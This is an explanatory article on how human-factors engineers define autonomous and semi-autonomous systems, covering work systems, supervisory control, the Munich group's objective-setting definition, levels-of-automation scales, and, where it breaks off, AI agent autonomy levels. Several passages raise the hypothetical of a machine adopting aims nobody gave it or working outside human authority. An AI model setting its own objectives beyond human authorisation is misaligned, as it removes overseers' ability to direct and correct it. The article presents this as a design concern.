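# Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems in Human Factors: The Work-System Definition

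## Work systems, operators and supervisory control

Human factors, or ergonomics, is the study of how people interact with the other parts of a system, and the profession that applies this knowledge to design. Its practitioners work on cockpits, control rooms, cars and offices. As automation has spread through these, they have had to decide which machines to call autonomous and which merely automated. In the journal *Cognition, Technology & Work* in 2009, Schulte, Meitinger and Onken, engineers at the German armed forces' university in Munich, proposed that a machine is autonomous only if it replaces the human completely, including the human's ability to decide what the work is to achieve. Their definition builds on older ideas from German industrial engineers, who described people and equipment as one unit called a work system, and from American control engineers, who described the operator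 as a supervisor.

The field's two names, "ergonomics" and "human factors", have separate histories. According to *Was ist Ergonomie?*, a short history from the Technical University of Munich, the Polish writer Jastrzebowski proposed a science called ergonomics in 1857. The word then fell out of use until Murrell coined it again in England in 1949, from the Greek for work and law, while Americans settled on "human factors". The International Organization for Standardization's basic standard on the subject, *Ergonomics principles in the design of work systems* (2016), treats the two terms as synonyms and gives the discipline two aims, human well-being and the performance of the whole system. The ILO Encyclopaedia's *Goals, Principles and Methods* defines work broadly as any activity in which a person systematically pursues an objective, which includes childcare and sport as well as paid labour.

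Ergonomists study people and equipment together because neither behaves the same way without the other. A pilot moves the controls in response to the instruments, and the instruments show the effect of what the pilot has just done. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), the report of a workshop for the US National Research Council, describes how the field reached this view. After the Second World War, designers concentrated on the interface, using tables of experimental data to fit dials and levers to people's eyes and hands. Control engineers then began to model the whole loop from person to machine and back, and concluded that they could not analyse the two halves separately. By the early 1980s, computers were closing much of that loop themselves, while the person directed and oversaw them. Sheridan and Hennessy called themselves and their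 colleagues "neophytes" at designing for that arrangement.

### The work system

REFA, the German association for work studies, began in 1924 as a national committee on working times. According to TUM, its original job was to adapt Frederick Taylor's time and motion studies to German conditions. Schulte, Meitinger and Onken trace the concept of the work system to a 1984 REFA publication, which they think was probably the first to define it, but the concept is somewhat older. ISO published *Ergonomic principles in the design of work systems* in 1981. *50 Jahre DIN-Normenausschuss Ergonomie*, by Stowasser, Çakir and colleagues, notes that this standard grew out of a German one, DIN 33400, which the national standards body already regarded in 1975 as the overarching standard for all its ergonomic work.

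REFA defines a work system, in the wording of Dombrowski, Reimer and Riechel (2014), as an operational unit in which one or more people use resources, material and information to do a job under given conditions. Their paper, *Evaluation of Existing Work System Models with Particular Consideration of Demographic Change*, compares four German definitions on six features and rates only REFA's as fully covering "embedding", the place of the unit in the larger organisation. The ratings are the research group's own judgement, but embedding matters for Onken's later version, in which the purpose of the work normally comes from that larger organisation.

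Onken adapted the work system to flight in 2002, and Onken and Schulte (2010), in *Basics about Work and Human Cognition*, treat vehicle guidance as a work process like any other. The main input is the work objective, the purpose or mission that starts and defines the work. It usually comes as an order or instruction from another agency, which has its own work processes. Environmental conditions and supplies are also inputs, and they constrain what is possible. The outputs are the work result, which is a physical change in the world, and the current state of the work.

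A work system has two parts between its input and its result: the operating force and the operation-supporting means. Only the operating force pursues the whole work objective. It has the highest authority in the system, decides what happens during the work, and chooses which equipment to use and when. The operation-supporting means are everything it has to work with, from work-site furniture and unpowered tools to vehicles and computers, and each does part of the job. On a flight mission, the air crew is the operating force, and the supporting means include the aircraft, its autopilot and other automatic functions, and the ground infrastructure.

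ISO's current definition, reviewed and confirmed in 2021, superficially resembles Onken's. A work system comprises one or more workers and their equipment, "acting together to perform the system function" in a given workspace and environment, under the conditions that the work tasks impose. ISO's examples are a driver with a lorry and a cook in a restaurant kitchen. In ISO's definition, a worker is always a person and software is always equipment. Onken's operating force is a role defined by its authority and its grasp of the whole objective, and that description does not restrict the role to people. Schulte's group blurred this contrast in 2016 by renaming the operating force the "Worker" and the supporting means the "Tools". ISO's definition also does not include a work objective ordered from outside the system or rank the parts by authority.

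The two definitions have different purposes. ISO writes for managers, designers and workers' representatives who want jobs that people can do safely and well, and for that purpose it hardly matters who in the system is in command. ISO's definition requires a worker, so a machine operating with no people could not be a work system. Under Onken's definition, one can at least ask whether a machine could take over the operating force's role, and what it would have to be able to do.

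### Sub-tasks and work objectives

The boundary between the two parts depends on telling a sub-task from a work objective. Holding a speed is a sub-task. An automatic throttle can do it for hours, but holding a speed is not the purpose of a flight, and the right speed depends on the stage of the flight and where it is going. Flying from one place to another is a work objective. Somebody orders it, the crew can succeed or fail at it, and it moves people or cargo. It also determines the right speeds, heights and headings along the way.

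Sheridan and Hennessy report a scheme by Rasmussen and Lind that helps to place a given activity within a layered system. The reasons for a decision lie one level up, and the resources for carrying it out lie one level down. For example, an aircraft holds a certain speed because of the crew's plan for the flight, but the reason it is flying to Hamburg lies with whoever ordered the flight. An activity's level does not depend on its difficulty, so an automatic system that lands an aircraft in a gusting crosswind has still performed a sub-task.

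The boundary depends on the observer. For an airline's operations centre, the objective is the day's timetable, and a single flight is one item in it. Onken's scheme allows for this because the agency that issues the order is itself a work system. A whole mission may therefore become a sub-task of somebody else's work if a machine can fly it without a crew. Much of the disagreement about the word "autonomous" is about how to interpret this change from mission to sub-task.

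### The operator as supervisor

Crews now perform few of their sub-tasks by hand. The Volpe Center, a US transport research centre, estimates that pilots fly by hand for two to seven minutes of an airline flight. For the rest of the flight, they watch outside, talk to air traffic control and their company, and stand ready to take over. Engineers call this supervisory control, and its best-known theorist is Thomas Sheridan of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

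The term "supervisory control" comes from an analogy with managing staff. A supervisor gives general directions, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and then summarize what happened for the supervisor. The more intelligent the staff, the less the supervisor needs to be involved. In Sheridan and Hennessy's strict sense of the term, one or more people set the initial conditions for a computer, adjust it from time to time and receive information from it, while the computer closes the control loop through its own sensors and effectors. For example, an autopilot measures altitude, compares the reading with the set value and moves the control surfaces to remove the difference. In a looser sense, the term also covers a computer that expands a command into detailed actions without checking their effect. The two can look alike to the supervisor, who sees and acts only through the computer.

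Sheridan divides the supervisor's work into five functions, which form a cycle:

- Planning is deciding what to have the computer do, including setting subgoals under the goals already given. A crew chooses a route, a cruising height and a point at which to begin the descent.
- Instructing is putting the plan into the computer, in this case by programming the flight management system.
- Monitoring is watching the automation carry out its instructions and making small adjustments, such as a new value for speed.
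- Intervening is breaking into the automatic loop, to stop one task and start another or to deal with a fault by hand.
- Learning is drawing on the experience to plan better next time.

The supervisor's functions run on different time scales. Monitoring and adjusting form a loop with little or no delay. Supervisors take longer to return from an intervention to giving new instructions, and longer still to apply lessons to planning. The balance among the functions also varies by industry. In a nuclear power plant, automatic safeguards respond first to an extreme abnormality and the operators take the follow-up actions, but in less threatening failures the operators manage the whole event. In *Automation*, Sheridan treats diagnosing problems as a separate function between monitoring and intervening, which makes six functions.

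In work-system terms, the supervisor is the operating force, and the computer with its controllers belongs to the supporting means. Both frameworks also take purposes as given from outside, since Sheridan's supervisor plans under task goals that are already set and Onken's crew flies a mission that somebody else has ordered. Sheridan and Hennessy add that a supervisory control system can never be completely closed, because the human must remain able to set subgoals. They use "semiautonomous" more broadly than the Munich engineers later would, applying it to any low-level subsystem that runs its own loop between instructions, which would include an ordinary autopilot.

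### Conventional and cognitive automation

Onken uses the example of a mountain to show what such an autopilot lacks. An autopilot set to hold an altitude will hold it even if there is high ground ahead. It is working correctly, because the measured altitude matches the set value and there is no error to correct, right up to the impact. Only the crew knows that the flight is supposed to reach a destination and that the mountain is in the way.

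This is conventional automation, which performs a sub-task to a set value. According to the University of the Bundeswehr Munich's *Operator/Pilot Assistance*, the difficulty is that it leaves people with the demanding work of perceiving and understanding the situation, making decisions and planning what to do. Airliners also carry terrain alarms, but a terrain alarm deals with one foreseen hazard, and the crew still has to work out how to respond.

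Cognitive automation, in Onken's sense, uses knowledge of the work's objectives, the tasks that could serve them, and the current situation. The software that does this is a cognitive agent. In the design that Schulte, Meitinger and Onken describe, a developer writes models of objects and relations beforehand, and the agent matches sensor data against them as it runs to build a representation of the current situation. From that representation, it determines which of its possible goals now apply. It then looks for actions that would turn the present state into the desired one, puts them in order and issues the instructions.

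The Munich group used this design for a team of simulated uncrewed combat aircraft. When an onboard agent detects that its aircraft and another are closing on each other at the same height and a short distance apart, it recognises a collision danger, activates the goal of avoiding a collision, selects an evasive manoeuvre and sends the commands to the autopilot and flight management system. The aircraft keeps this conventional equipment, and the agent takes the pilot's place.

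The collision case alone differs little from a good alarm that also triggers a manoeuvre, since a designer foresaw collisions too. A better example from the same project is a route that crosses the range of an anti-aircraft missile site. The agent must choose between planning another route and having the site attacked, taking into account its orders and resources. An autopilot has no basis for this choice because its set value does not represent the purpose of the flight.

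### One operator and several aircraft

Under supervisory control, a computer runs the inner loops, so one person can look after several of them. Sheridan and Hennessy call this fanning-out of control a proven principle of organisation in both engineering and biology. But a supervisor cannot be aware of everything that happens in a complex system at once. They conjectured that a wider span of control increases both the complexity the supervisor experiences and the likelihood of losing control through some inappropriate action, unless the subordinates can interpret broad commands and exercise control locally.

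By the 2000s military planners wanted crews to supervise much more at once. They were discussing manned-unmanned teaming, in which a crew would direct several uncrewed aircraft, and their sensors or weapons, while flying its own aircraft. With conventional automation, the crew would have to select modes and enter values for every uncrewed aircraft and coordinate all the missions. Schulte, Meitinger and Onken thought this load would inevitably cause errors and declining performance. They cited no trial to support this, and how the supervisor's workload changes as machines grow more independent is a question for experiment.

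Schulte, Meitinger and Onken criticised as superficial the obvious remedy of making the uncrewed aircraft autonomous so that nobody would need to supervise them. They wrote that people would commonly expect such an aircraft to pursue the mission objective, react to events, work out and execute solutions without human intervention, and change the objective itself if the situation required. It would be the artificial equivalent of the operator. They asked what use anyone would have for a machine so completely detached from human input, and to answer that they had to define an autonomous system.

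## The work-system view: an autonomous system sets its own objective

Schulte, Meitinger and Onken (2009), in *Human factors in the guidance of uninhabited vehicles*, reached their definition through a thought experiment about a work system. They began with a crew and its equipment, added cognitive agents, let the agents gradually take over the crew's work, and then considered what to call the machine that remained. They submitted the paper in 2006, and it appeared online in 2008 and in the journal's 2009 volume. Its age matters less than it would in a paper about what machines can do, because the argument concerns a machine's role and where its orders come from.

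### Two places for a cognitive agent

Designers can put a cognitive agent in either part of a work system. An agent among the operation-supporting means receives tasks from the human operator, who supervises it as a pilot supervises an autopilot, although the tasks can be far larger. An agent in the operating force works on the whole objective alongside the operator, and the two negotiate who does what. Schulte and colleagues call the first relationship supervisory control and the second cooperative control. A single work system can have agents in both places, as well as conventional automation. *System-Ergonomic Design of Cognitive Automation* (Onken and Schulte, 2010) develops this combination at book length under the name "dual-mode cognitive design".

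An agent belongs to the operating force if it knows the whole objective and works towards it, however much or little it handles the controls. Agents in the operating force are called assistant systems. Schulte and colleagues compare some of them to a harbour pilot, who advises a ship's captain on the way to the dock but never touches the rudder. Such an assistant may have no means of acting on the vehicle, while others might take over full authority if the human operator became incapacitated. An agent that flies an uncrewed aircraft by itself for hours is still a supporting means if it is flying because the operating force told it to search a certain area.

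Members of an operating force pursue the same objective, but a supervisor and a supervised machine may have different goals. Schulte and colleagues warn that these goals are not guaranteed to always be compatible. For example, an uncrewed aircraft told to film a road may also have a standing goal of avoiding other aircraft, and may turn away when the operator most needs the picture. Supervision and cooperation are therefore separate engineering problems, even though military planners call both "teaming".

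The Munich group is less consistent about what a supporting agent knows. Gangl (2015), in *Kooperative Führung mehrerer unbemannter Luftfahrzeuge aus einem einsitzigen Kampfflugzeug*, a doctoral thesis from Schulte's institute, writes that supporting means do not know the overall objective and so cannot pursue it independently. That is true of an autopilot. But Onken's description of cognitive automation, which covers agents in both the operating force and the supporting means, requires comprehensive knowledge of the work's objectives, and an agent that receives a mission order has to interpret it before acting. Authority separates the two roles more reliably than knowledge does, because a supporting agent takes its tasks from the operating force and has no say over the rest of the work.

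### From crew member to replacement

Suppose a single pilot has an assistant agent. Early versions only watch the flight and point out what the pilot has overlooked. Later versions plan routes, operate the sensors and fly the aircraft when the pilot is busy. Schulte and colleagues observe that an agent's share of the operating force could grow until it covered everything the pilot did. The pilot could then, in theory, drop out of the work system.

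The paper introduces the ability to define one's own work objective, together with full authority, as a characteristic of a human operating force. If the machine that remains has an equivalent ability to set its own objective, Schulte and colleagues call it an artificial autonomous system. They need the word "artificial" because people are the original autonomous systems in this scheme.

An autonomous system therefore has to both replace the human and set its own objective. An agent that could set its own missions but shared the cockpit with a pilot would not qualify, because it would not have replaced the human. A machine that could fly any mission from take-off to landing without help, but flew only the missions people gave it, would not qualify either, because it could not set an objective. Engineers are much more likely to build this second kind of machine, so the paper has to classify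 it.

Schulte and colleagues oppose building fully autonomous machines, arguing that such a machine might adopt aims that harm people and that a machine outside human authority would be useless. They call a machine with every human ability except setting an objective highly automated or semi-autonomous. Because it still needs an objective, they place it among the supporting means of a higher-level work system with at least one human in the operating force. The machine takes instructions only from that operating force, and only the human there may define the overall objective.

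When a crew flies the plane to Hamburg, the crew is the operating force and the flight is its work objective. If a machine replaces the crew, the flight is just as long, and the machine still has to deal with weather, fuel and traffic. But the dispatcher who ordered the flight is now giving a task to a piece of equipment rather than to a crew with its own work system. The human-led operating force is now one level higher, and the flight has become a sub-task of the dispatcher's work.

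In this sense, "semi-autonomous" describes where a machine's task comes from, not how often anyone intervenes, so a machine could run unattended for months and still be semi-autonomous. The term also describes the machine's position in an organisation as much as its design. An engineer might establish whether a machine can generate its own objectives by inspecting the software, but would have to look at the organisation around it to find its operating force.

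This classification includes a recommendation, because Schulte and colleagues base the human-led work system on what they call the principal concept of human autonomy, which reserves the overall objective for people. A machine's lack of an objective would not by itself require a human leader, since another machine could in principle supply one. Under their concept, a chain of machines giving orders to machines would still need a human somewhere above it.

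### Why the other functions are not enough

A system's ability to set its own objective outweighs perception, planning and action combined because of how the Munich group defines a work system. According to Gangl, who follows Onken and Schulte's book here, a work system cannot exist without a work objective, which is the state of the environment that the work is meant to bring about. The work succeeds when the result matches the objective, and perceiving, planning and acting are good or bad only in relation to it. A machine that does all three is still doing someone else's work if that person set the objective.

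Human crews do not usually choose their missions either, which is an obvious problem for the definition. An airline crew flies the routes its airline schedules, and by that standard it is no more autonomous than the machine that might replace it. Schulte and colleagues can answer that they define autonomy by the ability to set an objective, whether or not that ability is used. They write that the objective "mostly" comes from outside, which leaves room for cases in which the operating force sets its own. Two pilots ordered to fly to Hamburg could still form a different objective, whereas a machine that can only accept or decline missions could not.

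This answer makes the ability hard to observe, since crews that follow orders give little sign of it. Schulte and colleagues offer no test for it and don't say how far a machine would have to depart from its orders to count as setting an objective. In the 2010 book's wording, as Gangl reports it, the human operators can set or change the work objective, and this is a fundamental property of an autonomous system. Changing an objective is a weaker requirement than inventing one. If a machine diverted a Hamburg-bound flight to Bremen because of fog, it would have changed the destination, but one could argue over whether it had changed the objective or only pursued the original one as well as it could.

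### Human factors without anyone on board

Schulte and colleagues ask in their paper's full title whether human factors in the guidance of uninhabited vehicles is an "oxymoron or tautology". They answer that the vehicle is a supporting means in a work system led by a human. Even when a vehicle carries nobody, somebody has to give it tasks, follow its progress and judge its results, so specialists in how people interact with machines still have something to study.

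Uncrewed aviation supports this point, since removing the cockpit moved the workplace to the ground. Gangl notes that an uncrewed aircraft normally needs at least one ground control station, from which people direct the aircraft and its payload, and a communication system to link the two. The International Civil Aviation Organization's prescribed term for the whole system was "remotely piloted aircraft system", which keeps the pilot in the name, though Gangl found it still rather uncommon in the mid-2010s.

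Given their definitions, Schulte and colleagues come close to the tautology in their title. If every machine worth building has a human in charge of it, then human factors applies to every machine worth building, and no observation could count against this. The conclusion also leaves open how much work there is for the specialist. Someone who sends one order a week to a fleet that otherwise runs itself and someone who supervises several aircraft in combat are both leading work systems. Their case for more research rests on a further claim, that expanding automation pushes people into supervising more machines, and more complicated ones, until they fail at it. We cannot settle this claim about workload and performance by definition.

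### A team of uncrewed aircraft

The paper applies its scheme to the Munich group's simulated team of uncrewed combat aircraft. One aircraft must attack the mission's main target, and the others protect the attacker. Some threats are known at the start, and others appear during the flight.

The agents' work begins when a sender called "command and control", which represents the operating force, sends a message requesting a mission. The agent interprets the order as a set of tasks and estimates the resources they will need. It accepts the mission if it has enough resources and otherwise refuses. The exchange follows a standard protocol for communication between software agents, under which the sender always receives an answer and, if the agent accepts, a report of the outcome.

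By accepting, the agent enters into a commitment, a pledge to carry out the task that the software represents explicitly. It drops the commitment when it has accomplished the mission, or when an unexpected change in the situation has made the mission unachievable. To coordinate several agents, Schulte and colleagues adopted a formula from the computer scientist Nicholas Jennings:

Coordination = commitments + conventions + social conventions + local reasoning

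Conventions specify when an agent should reconsider a commitment. Social conventions specify how it should behave towards other agents when its commitments change, for example by informing them. Local reasoning is an agent's ability to think about its own actions and the related actions of others.

In the aircraft team, these rules take the form of goals that become active in particular situations. If a task in an accepted mission has no aircraft committed to it, the goal of covering every task becomes active, and an agent proposes a commitment or requests one from another aircraft. If two aircraft have needlessly committed to the same task, an agent proposes or requests that one of them cancel. *Human-UAV Co-operation Based on Artificial Cognition* (Meitinger and Schulte, 2009) describes a case in which one agent has two tasks and another has none. The idle agent classes its own workload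 as low and the other's as high, which activates the goal of balancing the work. It then offers to take over one of the tasks, without needing a person to assign the tasks or approve the exchange. Once the commitments have changed, both workloads count as medium and the goal lapses.

These aircraft are semi-autonomous by the work-system definition because they decide only whether and how to carry out a mission that somebody else has defined, although their ability to refuse an order makes them very independent by everyday standards. An agent refuses a mission only when it lacks the resources, and the design gives it no way to conclude that the mission is not worth flying. When an agent drops a commitment it cannot achieve, it does not choose another mission to replace it. The aircraft negotiate who will do each task, but this does not change the mission's purpose.

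The agents determine goals, but this is different from setting their own objective. Meitinger and Schulte describe an aircraft flying home through the range of an air-defence site that has shut down but could start up again. No action available to the agent serves both its goals, getting home and keeping out of danger. In the simulation, it gave priority to one and then the other as the situation changed, and it flew a winding path that broadly satisfied both, though a specialised route-planning algorithm would have found a better one. Nobody had programmed a procedure for this problem, but a developer had already written both goals into the agent's stock of possible goals, and the agent worked out which mattered more at each moment.

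Agents can also take on tasks that were not in the order, such as dealing with a threat that appears in flight. In Rasmussen and Lind's layered scheme, the reason for the new task lies one level up, in the mission, so the agent has added a means to an end it already had. Means and ends would be harder to tell apart if an order were very vague. An aircraft told to "keep the area safe" would have to decide what that required, and it might make most of the choices its operators would call the objective. The mission orders in the paper are specific enough to avoid this.

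Schulte and colleagues report no experiment with human operators. For simulation results, they refer to earlier work in which the agents ran without a human team member, and they plan field tests. The example shows that engineers can implement this division of roles in software, but the 2009 journal paper has no data on whether a person can command such a team well.

Meitinger and Schulte also ran experiments with people, and published the results separately. Five experienced military aircrew each took an agent's place in the team and worked with one or three of the uncrewed aircraft. This arrangement fits awkwardly into the group's work-system theory, which treats an agent on an uncrewed aircraft as a supporting means. The whole team, including the human, received its mission order from an operator. The agents were meant to act as the human's peers, exchanging information about their commitments,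 although the human could also send task requests to any one of them or to all of them together. After interviewing the aircrew, Meitinger and Schulte recommended a hierarchical team whose members could still deviate from the leader's input when the situation required it.

Gangl's later design has a clearer chain of command. German Air Force pilots flew a single-seat fighter in a simulator and led several uncrewed aircraft. The pilot gave the uncrewed aircraft a mission order and divided the roles between them and the fighter. The uncrewed aircraft then divided their tasks among themselves, and the pilot coordinated the fighter's activities with the resulting schedule.

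Gangl also criticises a British project for its distribution of authority. In trials that the company QinetiQ ran for the UK Ministry of Defence, a pilot gave tasks to a pool of four uncrewed aircraft, one real and three simulated, while a system of software agents planned, allocated and coordinated the work. The pilot took no active part in the mission and could have done the same job from the ground. Gangl argues that if the pilot had joined in, the agents' control of planning would have made the pilot completely subordinate to a technical system. Under the 2009 definition, the agents would still have been semi-autonomous, because a human gave them their tasks. A machine can therefore direct much of what its human superior does during the work and still be semi-autonomous, provided that the human set the objective.

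### How the definition changed

Onken discussed the authority of cognitive agents at a NATO research meeting in Warsaw in 2002. In a passage that Schulte and colleagues quote, he wrote that an agent in the operating force had reached the highest level of decision authority in the work system, a level that only the human operator had held until then.

Authority of this kind covers decisions made during the work, so a crew can have it on a flight that somebody else ordered. In 2009, Schulte and colleagues included full authority in their account of an autonomous system, but their decisive criterion was the ability to define the objective. An agent with the authority that Onken described in 2002 would not count as autonomous under the 2009 account if it could not also define its mission, or if a human still shared the work. Few machines meet this criterion, and it shifts attention from how work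 is divided in the cockpit to the mission order that comes from outside.

Even in 2009 the wording varied. The paper's summary refers to an "ability" to define the objective, while the passage on semi-autonomous machines describes the human as "entitled" to define it. One could try to test whether a machine or person has the ability, but other people grant the entitlement, and they can withhold it from a machine that has the ability.

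In 2016, Schulte's group revised its scheme as a notation for describing teams of people and cognitive agents. The group settled on treating autonomy as an entitlement, restating the 2009 definition as the Worker's authorisation to define the work objective. It reserved this authorisation for humans, "for ethical and other reasons". The Worker, formerly the operating force, is the part of the system that knows and understands the objective and pursues it on its own initiative. The Tools, formerly the supporting means, perform tasks only when the Worker tells them to.

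The notation has symbols for people, cognitive agents and conventional tools, and two kinds of link between them. A hierarchical link, drawn as a green arrow, means that one component assigns tasks to another. A heterarchical link, drawn in blue, joins partners who pursue the objective together. The Worker always has a hierarchical link to the Tools. A human and an agent can be partners only if the agent is part of the Worker, and the scheme excludes arrangements in which an agent or a tool commands a human. The aircraft team of 2009 would appear as a human with a green arrow to a group of cooperating agents, each with a green arrow to its own aircraft. The notation cannot show an agent that is both the pilot's peer and one of the pilot's tools, as in Meitinger and Schulte's experiment.

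Two further changes affect the 2009 argument. First, the group now held that a work system must, by definition, include a human Worker. Tools alone have no purpose, so a machine without a human is a "mere technical artifact". Second, the group ruled out nesting one work system inside the Tools of another. In 2009, a machine that had replaced a crew took the place of a whole work system and then became part of a larger one, whereas the 2016 version treats it as a Tool from the start. When one organisation gives orders to another, as an airline's dispatchers do to a flight crew, the designer should draw two separate work processes, with the dispatchers' process supplying the objective for the flight.

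These rules make the scheme tidier but less useful for thinking about autonomous machines. Under the 2009 definition, one could describe a machine that had replaced its operators and set its own objective, and then give reasons against building it. The 2016 notation cannot represent such a machine, because it lacks a human Worker and so is not running a work system. If a machine adopted an aim that nobody had given it, an observer using the 2009 definition could ask whether it had become autonomous. Under the 2016 definition it could not be autonomous, because nobody had authorised it, and the observer would have to describe the event as a Tool acting outside its role. That rule is sensible for a designer who wants to keep people in charge, but it settles what a machine is capable of by definition rather than by observation.

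The Munich engineers do not always follow the definition in the rest of their vocabulary. The 2016 revision criticizes loose use of the word "autonomy" but keeps the fashionable phrase "human-autonomy teaming" for systems that are not autonomous in its own sense. Schulte and Donath (2019), in *Human-Autonomy Teaming*, likewise describe cognitive agents for "autonomous vehicle guidance" in systems they design for people and machines to share work. On its research page, Schulte's institute at the armed forces' university, the Universität der Bundeswehr München, still bases its theory on the worker and the tool and says that cognitive agents can take either role. It lists "autonomy" among the vague terms in which designers can get lost.

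## The degree view: autonomy as independence from human intervention

Most engineers use "autonomous" differently from the Munich group. They assume that somebody gives the machine its goal, and they call the machine autonomous to the extent that it reaches that goal without further help. In this sense, autonomy comes in degrees. A machine that a person steers constantly has almost none, a machine that finishes the job by itself has full autonomy, and "semi-autonomous" describes the machines in between.

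People already describe one another as more or less autonomous. A sales representative sent to Lisbon to find customers has a lot of autonomy if the employer hears nothing until the orders arrive, and very little if head office must approve every phone call. The employer chose the goal in both cases, so the difference lies in how independently the representative pursues it. Machines differ in the same way. One uncrewed aircraft may need approval before each turn, while another flies unattended for a month. Under the 2009 definition, neither is autonomous, because both get their missions from people. But anyone who has to staff the control room or certify the aircraft needs to know how much human intervention it requires.

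An observer can also measure independence from intervention by counting how often people step in and timing how long the machine runs between interventions. Schulte, Meitinger and Onken offered no comparable test for the ability to set an objective.

### How researchers use the word

The degree view is much more common, at least in robotics. *A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction* (Kim, Anthis and Sebo, 2024) reviewed 500 full papers from two conferences and two journals on human-robot interaction. Of these, 238 used "autonomous" only as a label, as in "autonomous social robot", without indicating what it meant. Another 235 stated or implied a definition. The remaining 27 used the word only when summarising other work or writing about human autonomy.

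In 178 of the 235 papers with a definition, about three quarters, autonomy meant what Kim and colleagues call operational autonomy, the degree to which a human operator is not involved while the robot runs. A robot vacuum cleaner that covers its assigned floor without help has full operational autonomy. In another 49 papers, it meant shared autonomy, in which person and robot both contribute. Most uses of "semi-autonomous" fall in this category. Some papers fitted more than one category. Only 98 of the 235 stated their definition explicitly, so the reviewers had to infer the rest, and most papers were classified by only one reviewer.

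Three papers concerned what Kim and colleagues call intentional autonomy, the degree to which the robot itself is involved in pursuing a goal. This resembles the Munich definition but requires less, since the robot need only be directed towards a goal and hold some internal representation of it. A robot that wanders at random has full operational autonomy and no intentional autonomy, while a robot that chooses its moves to win a game has a lot of intentional autonomy, even though somebody else decided it should play. The Munich group's simulated combat aircraft would also have a lot of it, because their software represents the mission explicitly, but they would still be semi-autonomous in the work-system sense. The review therefore found hardly any robotics papers that use "autonomous" for a machine that sets its own objective.

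These counts show how researchers use the term "autonomy", but that usage may not be right. The review also found that using the term loosely causes problems. One study reported that people trusted a robot more when it was more autonomous, and another that they trusted it less. Kim and colleagues think both results could be true, because the first study seems to have varied how much a human intervened and the second how sophisticated the robot's cognitive abilities were.

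### A scale with ten levels

The best-known scale for grading independence comes from undersea engineering. In the 1970s, commercial divers were dying while working in deep water, and engineers were developing teleoperators, remotely controlled vehicles with cameras and mechanical arms, to replace them. Nobody could build a robot that could do one-off underwater jobs entirely by itself, so designers had to decide how much of each job to give to a computer. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) graded the options on a ten-level scale in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*.

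At level 1 the computer gives no help, and at level 10 it decides everything and ignores the human. If an arm has to take a nut off a bolt, the computer at level 4 suggests one way of doing it and leaves the decision and the work to the operator. At level 5, it carries out its suggestion if the operator approves. At level 6, it gives the operator a limited time to object and then goes ahead. The arm may make identical movements at levels 5 and 6, but if the operator does nothing, the nut stays on at level 5 and comes off at level 6. From level 7 upwards the computer acts without consulting the operator, and the levels differ only in how much it has to report afterwards.

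The table in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?* (Cummings, 2014) takes this wording from a later version. *Industrial autonomous systems* (Müller, Müller and colleagues, 2021) quotes the original top level, at which the computer "does [the] whole job if it decides it should be done". A machine at that level could turn a job down on its merits, which the Munich group's aircraft cannot do, but it still could not think up a different job. The later wording drops any suggestion that the machine judges whether the job is worth doing.

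Because a single number doesn't show which parts of the work are automated, *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and doing it. A designer can set a different level of automation for each stage. A cockpit terrain alarm gathers and analyses information without help from the crew but leaves the flying to them. A remote arm that carries out exactly the movement its operator chose is automated only at the last stage. Both systems are semi-autonomous in the ordinary sense, but they would fail in quite different ways.

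Dividing the work by stage makes the description more accurate but gives up the single ranking. If one machine scores higher on analysis and another on action, the model does not determine which is more autonomous overall. This may not matter to a designer, who has to make each choice separately anyway, but it matters more to a regulator who wants a single cutoff.

Critics' deeper complaint is that the scales treat control as a fixed quantity, so that whatever the machine gains the person must lose. Kim and colleagues give drone swarms as a counterexample, since the drones do a great deal for themselves while the operator is still heavily involved. Cummings reports a similar criticism, that the scales divide up tasks and neglect collaboration, but defends them on practical grounds. Most engineers have little or no training in how people interact with complex systems, and many controls engineers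 regard the human as a disturbance to design out. The levels gave engineers a way to picture the alternatives and a vocabulary for arguing about them, though nobody meant the levels to be rigid design criteria.

### Definitions that include a given goal

Two official definitions say that the goal comes from outside the system. *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems* (ALFUS), a framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines autonomy as an unmanned system's own ability to sense, analyse, plan, decide and act in order "to achieve its goals as assigned by its human operator(s)". In 2017 an expert forum run by acatech, the German academy of engineering, called a system autonomous only if it can reach "a predetermined goal" independently and in a way suited to the situation, without human control or detailed programming. *Autonomous systems*, a glossary entry from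 the Bavarian research institute bidt, lists these alongside other definitions and notes one that contradicts them. That definition, from the international AI standard ISO/IEC 22989, requires the ability to modify the goal.

ALFUS also allows another machine to assign the goal, so a chain of command could consist entirely of autonomous machines. The Munich group requires a person at the top of any such chain.

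Acatech's phrase about detailed programming addresses a problem with the degree view. If autonomy were only the absence of human intervention, fire alarms and airbags would be highly autonomous, as bidt points out, because they have long acted without human control. bidt argues that an autonomous system must also handle tasks too complex for anyone to program each response in advance, so its developers cannot always predict what it will do.

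Müller and colleagues, engineers at the University of Stuttgart, reached a similar conclusion after studying about 200 publications. They distinguish a broad sense of autonomy, which requires only the absence of intervention, from a narrow sense, which they recommend for industry. In the narrow sense, an autonomous system "systematically and without external intervention, achieves its set objectives despite uncertain environmental conditions". It may choose intermediate goals but may not change its overriding goals, which are fixed before it starts work.

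The Stuttgart and Munich engineers describe nearly the same machine, one that plans, adapts and creates its own intermediate goals to serve a purpose someone else has fixed. The Stuttgart engineers call it autonomous, while the Munich engineers call it semi-autonomous. Examining the machine more closely wouldn't settle the disagreement, because both groups agree about what it does.

According to Müller and colleagues, autonomy was originally a legal and philosophical term for the right of a person or nation to govern itself without interference. Engineers adopted the term in the second half of the twentieth century and used it to describe a property of systems, asking what a system would need in order to act sensibly on its own. The Munich group's 2016 definition, which refers to authorisation, moves back towards the older meaning. Engineers who want to specify and test a machine have good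 reason to prefer the newer one, because they can test a machine's abilities but not its rights.

### Autonomy as a design decision

Researchers now also apply the degree view to software agents, which are programs, usually built around a language model, that carry out tasks by browsing the web, running code or using other software. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng and colleagues (2025) define an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developers designed it to operate without its user's involvement. They distinguish five levels by what the user still has to do.

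| Level | User's role | What the agent does | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Helps when asked and may suggest actions | Plans and directs all the work |
| 2 | Collaborator | Plans and works alongside the user | Edits the plan and takes over any task |
| 3 | Consultant | Leads the work and asks for advice | Gives feedback but may be unable to take direct control |
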